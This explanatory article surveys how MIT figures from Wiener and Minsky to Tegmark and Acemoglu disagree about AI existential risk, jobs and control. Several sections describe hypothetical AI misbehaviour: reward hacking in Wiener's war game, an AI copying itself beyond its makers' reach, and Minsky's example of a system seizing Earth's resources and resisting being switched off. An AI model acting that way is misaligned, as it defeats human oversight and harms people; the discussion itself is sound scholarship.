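# How MIT faculty disagree about the existential risk of AI

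## The people, the positions and the questions in dispute

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has been a centre of research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and its professors have argued about the technology's dangers for nearly as long. Part of that argument concerns existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Max Tegmark, a physicist, thinks this risk is large and near, and campaigns to stop companies from building machines smarter than people. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thinks people habitually overestimate how fast AI will advance. Daron Acemoglu and other economists worry mostly about what a few companies will do to jobs, wages and democracy with more ordinary AI.

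### The people

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician who taught at MIT from 1919, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 he published an early warning about machines that pursue the wrong goal too quickly for anyone to intervene. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and expected machines to match human intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later argued that people should never hand certain decisions to computers.

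Tegmark, a Swedish-American cosmologist, has been in the physics department since 2004 and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, according to Edge's *Max Tegmark* and WGBH's *Max Tegmark*. His research group at MIT has also moved towards AI and tries to turn neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can read, into systems that people can understand. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Max Tegmark*, he writes that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that he will trust a superintelligence only if he can prove it is beneficial.

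Frank Wilczek came to the same department in 2000, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and is now emeritus, according to MIT Physics' *Frank Wilczek*. AI is not his field, but in 2014 he, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short article urging people to take superintelligent machines seriously.

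Brooks joined the faculty in 1984. From 1997 to 2007 he directed the AI laboratory and then its larger successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He co-founded the robot maker iRobot and is now chief technology officer of another robotics firm, Robust AI. He too is emeritus, and his page at the laboratory, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, includes a note to applicants that he has no research group and no students.

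The last three people are economists. Acemoglu is an Institute Professor (MIT Economics, *Daron Acemoglu*). Simon Johnson is a professor of entrepreneurship at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He and Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for their work on institutions (MIT Stone Center, *Meet the Team*). David Autor, a professor in the economics department, studies how technology and globalisation change jobs and earnings. His topics include how AI might extend workers' expertise, according to the MIT Stone Center. The three direct a research centre on inequality and the future of work. At its launch in November 2025, Acemoglu said that the industry's business models and its pursuit of human-level AI do not fit the kind of AI that would help workers (MIT News, *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches*).

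### The terms

These people share a vocabulary, though not always its meanings.

Existential risks from AI include human extinction, for example through an AI-designed virus, and a future in which machines leave the surviving humans no say over what happens to them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts polls AI researchers about both, asking about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to answer that poll because he thought many of its questions came from the perspective of people already worried about doom.

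"Catastrophic" is a far lower bar than extinction. A study of expert opinion by MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A million deaths is about one in every eight thousand people alive, so quoting a probability of AI catastrophe as a probability of extinction is a very large mistake.

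Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. One such system could replace a firm's bookkeeper, translator and lawyer. But definitions vary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined AGI for the experts he surveyed as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system might meet that definition and still be very bad at running an office, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be predicting different events.

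Superintelligence goes further, meaning AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's petition against it. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reproduced this definition in September 2026. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, generals and negotiators at their own work would come closer. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity.

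Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what designers or users intended, as when an assistant told to free up disk space deletes a family's only copies of its photographs. A misaligned system can still be under human control, as this one is, because the family can switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers its makers cannot reach.

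Acemoglu uses "loss of control" in another sense. In an interview at Oxford for elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, he called it a much better frame for regulation than safety in the abstract. He said decision-makers and the democratic process are already losing control to AI because a handful of companies are developing it to automate work and centralise power. An AI system could follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still leave voters with less say over their lives.

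Tool AI is AI that developers build for limited purposes and keep under human direction. One example is a program that marks suspicious patches on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Acemoglu favours this kind of AI, and described to the same newspaper a system that tells an electrician about past faults in the appliance in front of him. Tegmark treats superintelligence as the opposite of tool AI. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he argued that people should regard it as a new species, since a species is something that can maintain its own complexity and copy itself, and an AI system can do both.

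### Five questions

When professors disagree in public about existential risk, the argument usually slides between several questions that have separate answers:

1. Can anyone build superintelligence, and if so, when?
2. Could people control it?
3. Which harms of AI come first?
4. Does attention to one harm draw attention away from another?
5. Who should decide what companies build?

Views on timing vary widely. Tegmark told CBS News that what is new is "that we're getting so close to being outsmarted". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a range of one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, announced that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent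 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Meta is one of the companies trying to build it, though Wang also called on the whole industry to change course.

Acemoglu's view on timing is less clear than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. He told elDiarioAR that AI is still far from being a superhuman force. But Tatar-inform's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*, a Russian summary of his interview with the German magazine *Spiegel*, reports him saying that merely coming close to superintelligence would end the labour market, and that this threat could arise within ten years. Both remarks have been translated, so the exact wording is not fully reliable, but they show that he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

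A person can doubt that superintelligence is near and still think nobody could control it. Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if societies allow a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. His estimate assumes that race, which he wants to prevent. In the same report, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the probability of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Loss of control is not the same event as extinction, and the difference between the two numbers is little evidence of how far the two men disagree.

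Tegmark also sees some hope of controlling AI. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that people avoid relying on powerful neural networks directly and instead have them write ordinary programs, each with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. His team's success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He conjectured that the smarter the network, the larger the share of its knowledge people could extract in this checkable form, which might make even superintelligent AI more controllable. However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody has written a specification for "good for humanity".

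Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue goals on their own but are brittle, and that people mistake this for progress towards superintelligence. He argued this in one of a series of public posts in October 2026. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the posts with replies by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this combination is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. Gans seems right on this point, because evidence that current systems are brittle bears on how soon superintelligence might arrive but does not show that it would be safe.

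When people ask which harms come first, "first" can mean soonest or most important, and they switch between the two meanings without noticing. Acemoglu puts job losses, inequality and the erosion of democracy at the top of his list. He told elDiarioAR that nothing can be ruled out, but that extinction is not the main threat. Tegmark could accept that job losses will come before anything worse and still rank extinction higher because, unlike damage to a labour market, it cannot be reversed.

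Acemoglu also says the debate over existential threats draws attention away from nearer dangers and from how limited AI still is. This is a claim about how journalists, voters and legislators behave, and in principle someone could measure it. There are individual cases for and against it. One counterexample is the CBS News report that carried Tegmark's warning, which also covered the danger that a few companies would own superintelligence. In that report Kokotajlo connected the two fears, predicting "the most intense concentration of power in human history" if the companies kept control. But an article that covers both subjects isn't evidence of how a legislature would behave if it had time for only one bill.

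Acemoglu argues, in the posts that Gans collected, that if AI will transform every part of life, as the industry claims, a democratic society cannot leave its direction to experts. He lists four opposing arguments: polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making, most citizens do not understand AI well enough, competition between companies and between the United States and China provides enough discipline, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He finds much of this unconvincing, and responds to the point about polarisation that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

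Gans objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains until people understand it better. He says this would put experimentation in the hands of a few, and he would rather let people use AI and deal with the damage afterwards, as societies do with badly behaved humans. His argument is strong for harms that a society can survive and repair, but it does not apply to human extinction. Who should decide how AI is used therefore depends, more than either economist says, on whether people can control it. In asking why people should ever consent to stop being in charge of the Earth, Tegmark is also demanding that a few companies not settle the matter alone.

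An invented case shows how these questions get confused with one another. Two state legislators, Ruth and Daniel, have one afternoon for a hearing on AI. Both think superintelligence could arrive within twenty years, with a one in ten chance that people would lose control of it. They also expect lost jobs and concentrated power to come sooner, and want elected bodies to decide what companies may build. They differ only on the fourth question. Ruth believes an hour on extinction will fill the news and crowd out the testimony about jobs, while Daniel believes it will bring in viewers who then stay for the rest. She tells a reporter that talk of extinction is a distraction, and he says that ignoring extinction is reckless. The next day, the reporter's story describes them as a sceptic and an alarmist.

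### How far these people represent MIT

Each of these people speaks for himself. MIT takes no side, and it houses both Tegmark's research group and the economists' centre. There appears to be no published survey of what its faculty think about existential risk from AI, so nobody can say which view is most common among its thousand or so professors, or how many of them have a view. The nine people discussed here were chosen because they are well known, so they are a poor sample of the faculty. Three have Nobel prizes, and only four (Tegmark, Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor) are on the regular faculty today.

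The FutureTech study carries MIT's name, but it surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries rather than the MIT faculty. The researchers questioned them in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning a million deaths or the equivalent. With reasonable, affordable precautions, the number fell to five. The researchers warned against adding the probabilities together because the categories overlap. The five harms that the experts thought most severe include the concerns of more than one camp: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive pressure, false information and the centralisation of power.

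Many MIT researchers hold positions somewhere between those of Tegmark, Brooks and Acemoglu. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Neil Thompson, who directs FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that nobody would tolerate risks of this size in nuclear power or aviation. His colleague Peter Slattery said that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down, and that laws and treaties may therefore become necessary.

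## Wiener's warning of 1960, and Samuel's and Minsky's answers

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about what could go wrong with machines that learn, and *Science* published a version of it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in May 1960. Wiener thought machines could already outdo their designers in some respects, which made them both effective and dangerous. He entirely rejected the view, held by many people, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

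### Machines that learn

His main evidence was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. Neither people nor computers can work through every possible continuation of a game. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, put the number of possible choices in a game at 10 to the power of 40. The program therefore relied on rough judgements. In the simplest kind of game-player, the programmer gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as how many pieces the machine is ahead and how freely they can move. The machine adds up the weights and picks the move with the highest total. Such a player is rigid, so a trick that beats it once will beat it again.

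A learning program stops playing from time to time to review its past games. It looks for the weights that best distinguish the games it won from those it lost, then plays on with them. Suppose the programmer had counted each piece as ten points and each available move as one. If cramped positions usually lost, the program may raise the value of a move to four and begin giving up pieces to gain room. The programmer never told it to do that and might well take it for a blunder. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the people who had written them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

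Wiener accepted that people might always be able to work out, sooner or later, how a machine they had built behaves. But if a machine acts much faster than people do, it can finish its task, and do its damage, before anyone has worked this out. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before he has time to react.

An off switch does not solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener illustrated this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a very fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information to know that he should. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines had to keep pace with what the machines could do.

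### The purpose put into the machine

This matters mainly when the machine is not doing what its owner wants. Wiener thought that would happen often, and he explained why with old stories about magic that carries out orders literally. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he cannot stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him £200 in consolation.

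The stories describe different failures. The apprentice wants water, and a way to stop the broom would save him. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but by a means he would never have accepted, and he learns of it too late to stop it.

Wiener gave two modern examples, a factory and a war. A bottle factory whose program aims only at maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the more serious military example, Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the scoring rules. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might get a winning score while sacrificing everything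 else, including the nation's survival. He wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now call the failure in the war game reward hacking, and AI companies were dealing with real cases of it in 2026.

This argument applies even to a machine that has no desires, as long as its objective leaves something out and it is powerful and fast enough for the omission to matter.

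Wiener also made a weaker argument in the article. Slaveholders want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek slave running the life of a duller Roman master. He thought that improvements in machines were bringing the world closer to the machine rule that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. But the Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine would have any.

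### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, attacked Wiener on this point. His refutation appeared in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes its central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. He said that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human beings are as mechanical as their machines. The dispute reached the press, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts reassure readers that electronic brains will not take over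 the world.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but it does not answer the story of the monkey's paw. The father in that story never wished for his son's death, yet his wish led to it. If everything a machine does follows from its instructions, so do the consequences of a mistake in them. The bottle factory that ruins its owner is carrying out intentions he specified in advance. The trouble would start with Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who supplies a goal and a method for finding ways to reach it has not inspected every way the method might find.

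Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about whether machines have wills of their own than this exchange suggests. In 1952 Wiener had written that the danger lay in machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he expressly ruled out an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted the passage in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani and said its conclusion was still valid. In the same comments he accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and said that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. But in both Wiener's bottle factory and his war game, a machine acts on a human failing too fast for anyone to correct it.

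The main disagreement was over whether people could correct machines in time, and Samuel's account of his own program supports Wiener on this point. Samuel told Fortune that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, not because it knew anything he could not know. A person who needs years to check a move would be too slow to correct it before the machine plays.

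Samuel had a better argument, which Burck also reported. He said that people must understand how to instruct a machine before it can do something clever, so human understanding has to grow before machines can improve, and human control grows with it. He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how brain cells connect to build a reasonable copy. The article added that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, but its own assumptions of 10 billion cells at 5 cents each and up to 10,000 connections per cell at 1 cent each give a total of about $1 trillion.

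Engineers have since built very capable machines without that understanding. To make a modern language model, they run an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of connection strengths until the results improve. They don't need to know how the finished network works, and mostly they don't. Samuel's argument was reasonable for programs that people write line by line, but it already fit his own checkers player less well, because that program set its own weights.

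### Jobs and power

Wiener had spent years warning about people, so the complaint that he blamed machines for people's failings is odd. In an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* (1947), he refused a request for information about guided missiles. Two years later he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. That letter is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*.

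A leading industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic control equipment. The technical solution he had in mind was a cheap, fast computer that takes readings from thermometers and light sensors, moves machinery in response, and monitors the movement to correct itself. Manufacturers could mass-produce it, and it would lead to "the factory without employees". He told Reuther that the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous in the hands of industry as it then was.

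Wiener turned the company down, but he saw that refusing would achieve little, since other people would soon have the same idea. So he offered to help the union, without payment, with either of two policies. It could take part in making the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that worked for labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with an honest labour policy, but he admitted that he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with the technology and strong enough to keep hold of it.

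Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made industry replace workers who had left for the military. The Korean War began ten months later and brought no such slump. In 1969, at the end of the twenty years, unemployment in the United States averaged about 3.5%. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, concluded that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted never happened. But according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the first wave of automation put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. In 1981, Samuel thought that Wiener and most of his contemporaries had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world, and especially how much even menial factory work depends on sight. He still considered Wiener's view of what the automatic factory would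 do to society valid.

The union never adopted Wiener's plan. Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would have given employers less reason to replace men with machines, and later supported job training and federal aid for distressed communities, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Wiener became convinced that labour leaders had too narrow a view of what was coming.

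Also in 1949, he drafted an essay for the New York Times, *The Machine Age*, that discussed both unemployment and machines that follow instructions literally. The newspaper never printed it, and it lay in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in 2012. Freethink quotes Wiener's warning in it that machines will do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". Wiener already used the examples of the monkey's paw and the nominal victory on points in this essay. He also predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners went on valuing human beings as they already did.

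*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) took these ideas to a wide audience. In a passage quoted by Mattick (1962), Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and said that anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's conditions. He predicted that the resulting slump would make the 1930s look like a joke. He also argued in the book that a small group of people could use machines, though helpless by themselves, to tighten its control over everyone else. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on people, because using such machines well will demand a great deal of human honesty and intelligence (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

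It made sense for Wiener to link these fears, because in each case someone gives a powerful machine a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. But the two cases need different remedies. The general who trains his machine on a bad war game loses what he values, and better rules for the game would prevent that. The factory owner may get the profits he wanted while his workers are harmed, and stating his goal better would not help them. Tegmark has mostly addressed the general's problem, while Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor have mostly addressed the workers'.

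### Minsky's forecasts

Wiener reported his friends' guess that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to make a forecast himself. His friends were right, as a program first earned a master's rating in 1983. Marvin Minsky made bolder forecasts. He told Fortune in 1964 that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways, and that a machine capable of a reasonable conversation might be ten years off. He added that it might take only five if researchers worked hard, and might never arrive if they loafed.

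People who mock early AI researchers usually quote a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. The Fortune forecast is safer to judge him by, but it was still much too optimistic about conversation. Within a couple of years, Weizenbaum's ELIZA gave some people the impression of a conversation, mostly by turning their own statements back on them. Programs that could converse sensibly on almost any subject arrived in the 2020s, about half a century later than forecast.

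The thirty years ended in 1994, when Minsky published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in Scientific American. Minsky (1994) acknowledged that little had come of the earlier hopes. He wrote that a computer program halted or produced rubbish when anything went slightly wrong, while a person would try something else. He added that human thought had many ingredients, and that every machine built so far lacked dozens or hundreds of them. He later called terms like "consciousness", which pack many such ingredients together, "suitcase words". His earlier forecast that computers would be smarter "in many ways" is too vague to judge right or wrong. By 1994 computers were far better than people at arithmetic and stronger than all but the best at chess, but they could not understand a children's story.

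### Machine successors

None of this changed his view of where AI would lead, and he looked forward to it. He argued in his essay that medicine had done nothing to lengthen the maximum human lifespan, so people would replace their worn-out body parts one by one, and eventually their brains, until they had turned themselves into machines. Engineers would assemble the new brains atom by atom. These could think a million times faster than human brains, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

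Minsky rejected the division between "us" and "them", so he did not think it made much sense to ask whether machines would replace "us". He preferred to call the future machines our "mind-children", as the roboticist Hans Moravec did. In his most quoted line, which appears in QuoteWise's *Will robots inherit the earth?*, he answers his title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children."

More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement. Even if Tegmark and Minsky had both predicted that machines would run the Earth and no biological humans would remain, Tegmark would have called that future a catastrophe, while Minsky might have called it growing up.

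Even so, Minsky's essay moves too quickly from extending human lives to building new minds. A woman who replaces her own failing brain a piece at a time has chosen to do so and may reasonably regard the result as herself. A company that builds a new machine mind has not extended anyone's life or asked the people whom that mind might displace. Calling the machine a child also assumes that it will inherit something its parents value, and Minsky himself had written a decade earlier that it might not.

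### An innocent goal

He had done so in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. The online reference Longterm Wiki dates the original to 1983, but the copies in circulation are dated October 1984. One of these copies, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), says that Minsky considerably revised the text for the web, so quotations from it do not always match. In the original he says that "the ultimate risk" will come when people design programs to pursue goals and also "to make themselves grow increasingly powerful". People would be tempted to do this partly for the power and partly to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. Like Wiener, he compared such a machine to a genie offering wishes. He thought the slightest carelessness in designing machines that strong could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours, and that those goals might be well-meaning.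 One of his examples was Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots set out to protect people from harming themselves.

A more famous example is attributed to Minsky on weaker evidence. Someone asks an AI system to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The system takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers that will help it find a proof. Writers usually trace the example back to the 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which reports that Minsky "once suggested" it. This second-hand report came twenty years after the afterword, and nobody seems to have found the example in Minsky's own publications, so the afterword is much better evidence of what he thought.

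The example gives a reason for a machine without wishes of its own to take control, which Wiener's comparison with slaves did not. More computers make a proof more likely, and the goal sets no limit on their number. People are using the land and electricity that the computers need, and they might switch the system off before it finishes. Taking control is then a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because the system derives it from a harmless instruction by ordinary planning.

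A machine clever enough to conquer the Earth would probably know that nobody wanted it to, and this is a common objection to the example. But that knowledge would change its behaviour only if somebody had given it the goal the mathematician meant rather than the one she typed. A stronger objection is that a program that only searches for proofs on one computer has no way to acquire a second. The example works only for a system that can plan and act on the outside world, with nobody limiting the resources it may use.

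Minsky would not have been reassured by Samuel's claim that such a system merely follows its program. In a 1985 speech, excerpted on the personal website Zhurnaly, he made fun of people who said that artificial intelligence was "just programs". They were right, he said, but only in the way that a living thing is nothing but a bunch of atoms. Minsky was happy to suppose that human beings were as mechanical as their machines, an idea Samuel had thought absurd.

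## Weizenbaum's case against giving computers human judgement

Minsky was comfortable with the idea that people are machines, but his colleague Joseph Weizenbaum thought it was already doing harm. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum complained about a colleague who called the brain "merely a meat machine", a phrase usually attributed to Minsky. Without trying to refute the claim, he objected that it addressed an engineer's question, and that people absorbed in that question stop asking whether they need the machines at all. He had come to this view partly because of what happened to a program he wrote.

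### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, which printed its reply on the same typewriter. The program itself could only find words and rearrange text. A separate file, called a script, contained everything it needed for a particular kind of conversation. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) mentioned scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' own statements back to them.

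A script consists mainly of keywords with rules attached. Keywords can have a rank, such as 5 for "my" in one of Weizenbaum's examples, and those without a number count as 0. The program reads the sentence from left to right, replaces some words as it goes ("my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I"), and works on the highest-ranked keyword. It tries that keyword's decomposition rules in order. Each is a pattern that divides a matching sentence into numbered pieces, and each comes with several reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply from the pieces.

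Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". The only keyword is "you", and after ELIZA replaces it with "I", the sentence reads "I are very helpful". The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The second requires "I are", with any number of words on either side, so it matches and divides the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The first template for this pattern is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth piece, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the pattern matches, the program uses the next template to avoid repeating itself. ELIZA doesn't use the meaning of "helpful", and would handle "You are very triangular" in the same way.

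When a sentence contains no keyword, the program types a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user says near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA types back a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program produced this reply, which looks like a therapist's insight, by applying two simple rules. It had stored the earlier sentence because it contained "my", and it retrieved that sentence because "Bullies" was not on its list of keywords.

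Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, and this assumption makes the question seem intelligent.

### The people who confided in it

Weizenbaum hoped that, after his explanation, readers would stop marvelling at ELIZA and decide they could have written it themselves. But some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. In 1966 he already saw "a certain danger" that went beyond ELIZA. People were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and they had to judge whether to believe it. If a program as simple as ELIZA could create an illusion of understanding, people might also see judgement where there was none.

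*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him. Users wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it.

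Wanting privacy with the program is weaker evidence of delusion than it seems, because people also want privacy for their diaries without thinking a diary understands them. The therapists' interest is harder to dismiss. In 1966, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues proposed that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. Weizenbaum had assumed that therapists help people by coming to understand them, and he had not imagined that even one practising psychiatrist would want to replace that understanding with pure technique.

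According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot or an AI program. He wanted to study how people come to see intelligence in a machine. Soon after he published his article, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote an imitation in Lisp, the main language of AI research, and it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. People came to think of ELIZA as an AI program, the mistake Weizenbaum had set out to study. His own version fell out of use. Lane, Hay and colleagues later found a printout of it among his papers at MIT and ran it on a simulation of the original computer, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025).

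### Systems that nobody understands

By 1972 Weizenbaum was less worried about chat programs than about the programs that governments and armies used. Some programs, such as the chemistry program DENDRAL, rested on an explicit theory, so anyone who thought a result was wrong could look up the theory and argue with it. But the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam were patchworks that teams had put together over many years. By the time they came into use, most of the programmers had left and nobody understood the whole. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people might understand a machine's behaviour only long after it had finished its task, and said this had now happened.

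Weizenbaum thought officials were making decisions by rules that nobody could state and that nobody dared change for fear of breaking the system. He thought this left nobody responsible for the decisions. When his father settled arguments by saying "it is written", the young Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him. The Pentagon's systems had no author he could disagree with in this way.

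The essay also describes the closest thing in his work to an existential risk. Because people die, each generation has to learn its culture anew and loses part of it. Computer systems that people depend on and cannot change might instead pass from one generation to the next, always growing, until they had produced "a world without values" in which what counts as a fact was settled long ago and forever. This would be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even if nobody died. It would require only bad software that people can't do without, not superintelligence. However, Weizenbaum gave no evidence that things would go so far. His examples of unchangeable software were the operating systems of certain large computers, which their owners scrapped long ago.

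### Deciding and choosing

*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) turned these worries into a moral argument. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Lederberg called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

In the book, Weizenbaum distinguished between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculating which option is best, given a goal and a way of weighing the options, and a programmer can in principle get a computer to do it. Choosing takes judgement, which lets people compare things that have no common measure. He thought people acquire judgement only by living a human life.

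A parole board can decide whether a prisoner's record puts his risk of committing another crime below 20%, but it has to choose whether 20% is low enough to release a man whose mother is dying. A programmer could assign a numerical weight to the mother's illness, but someone would still have to choose that weight, and for thousands of prisoners he had never met.

Weizenbaum granted that computers might sometimes reach the correct verdict or diagnosis, but held that people still ought not to give them the task, because they would reach it on a basis that no human being should accept. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, describes his question as whether computers should do certain things, rather than whether they could. The tasks he wanted to keep from them included law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, according to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't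 do*.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever part of experience language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked. For example, voters in an election want officials to treat them as anonymous.

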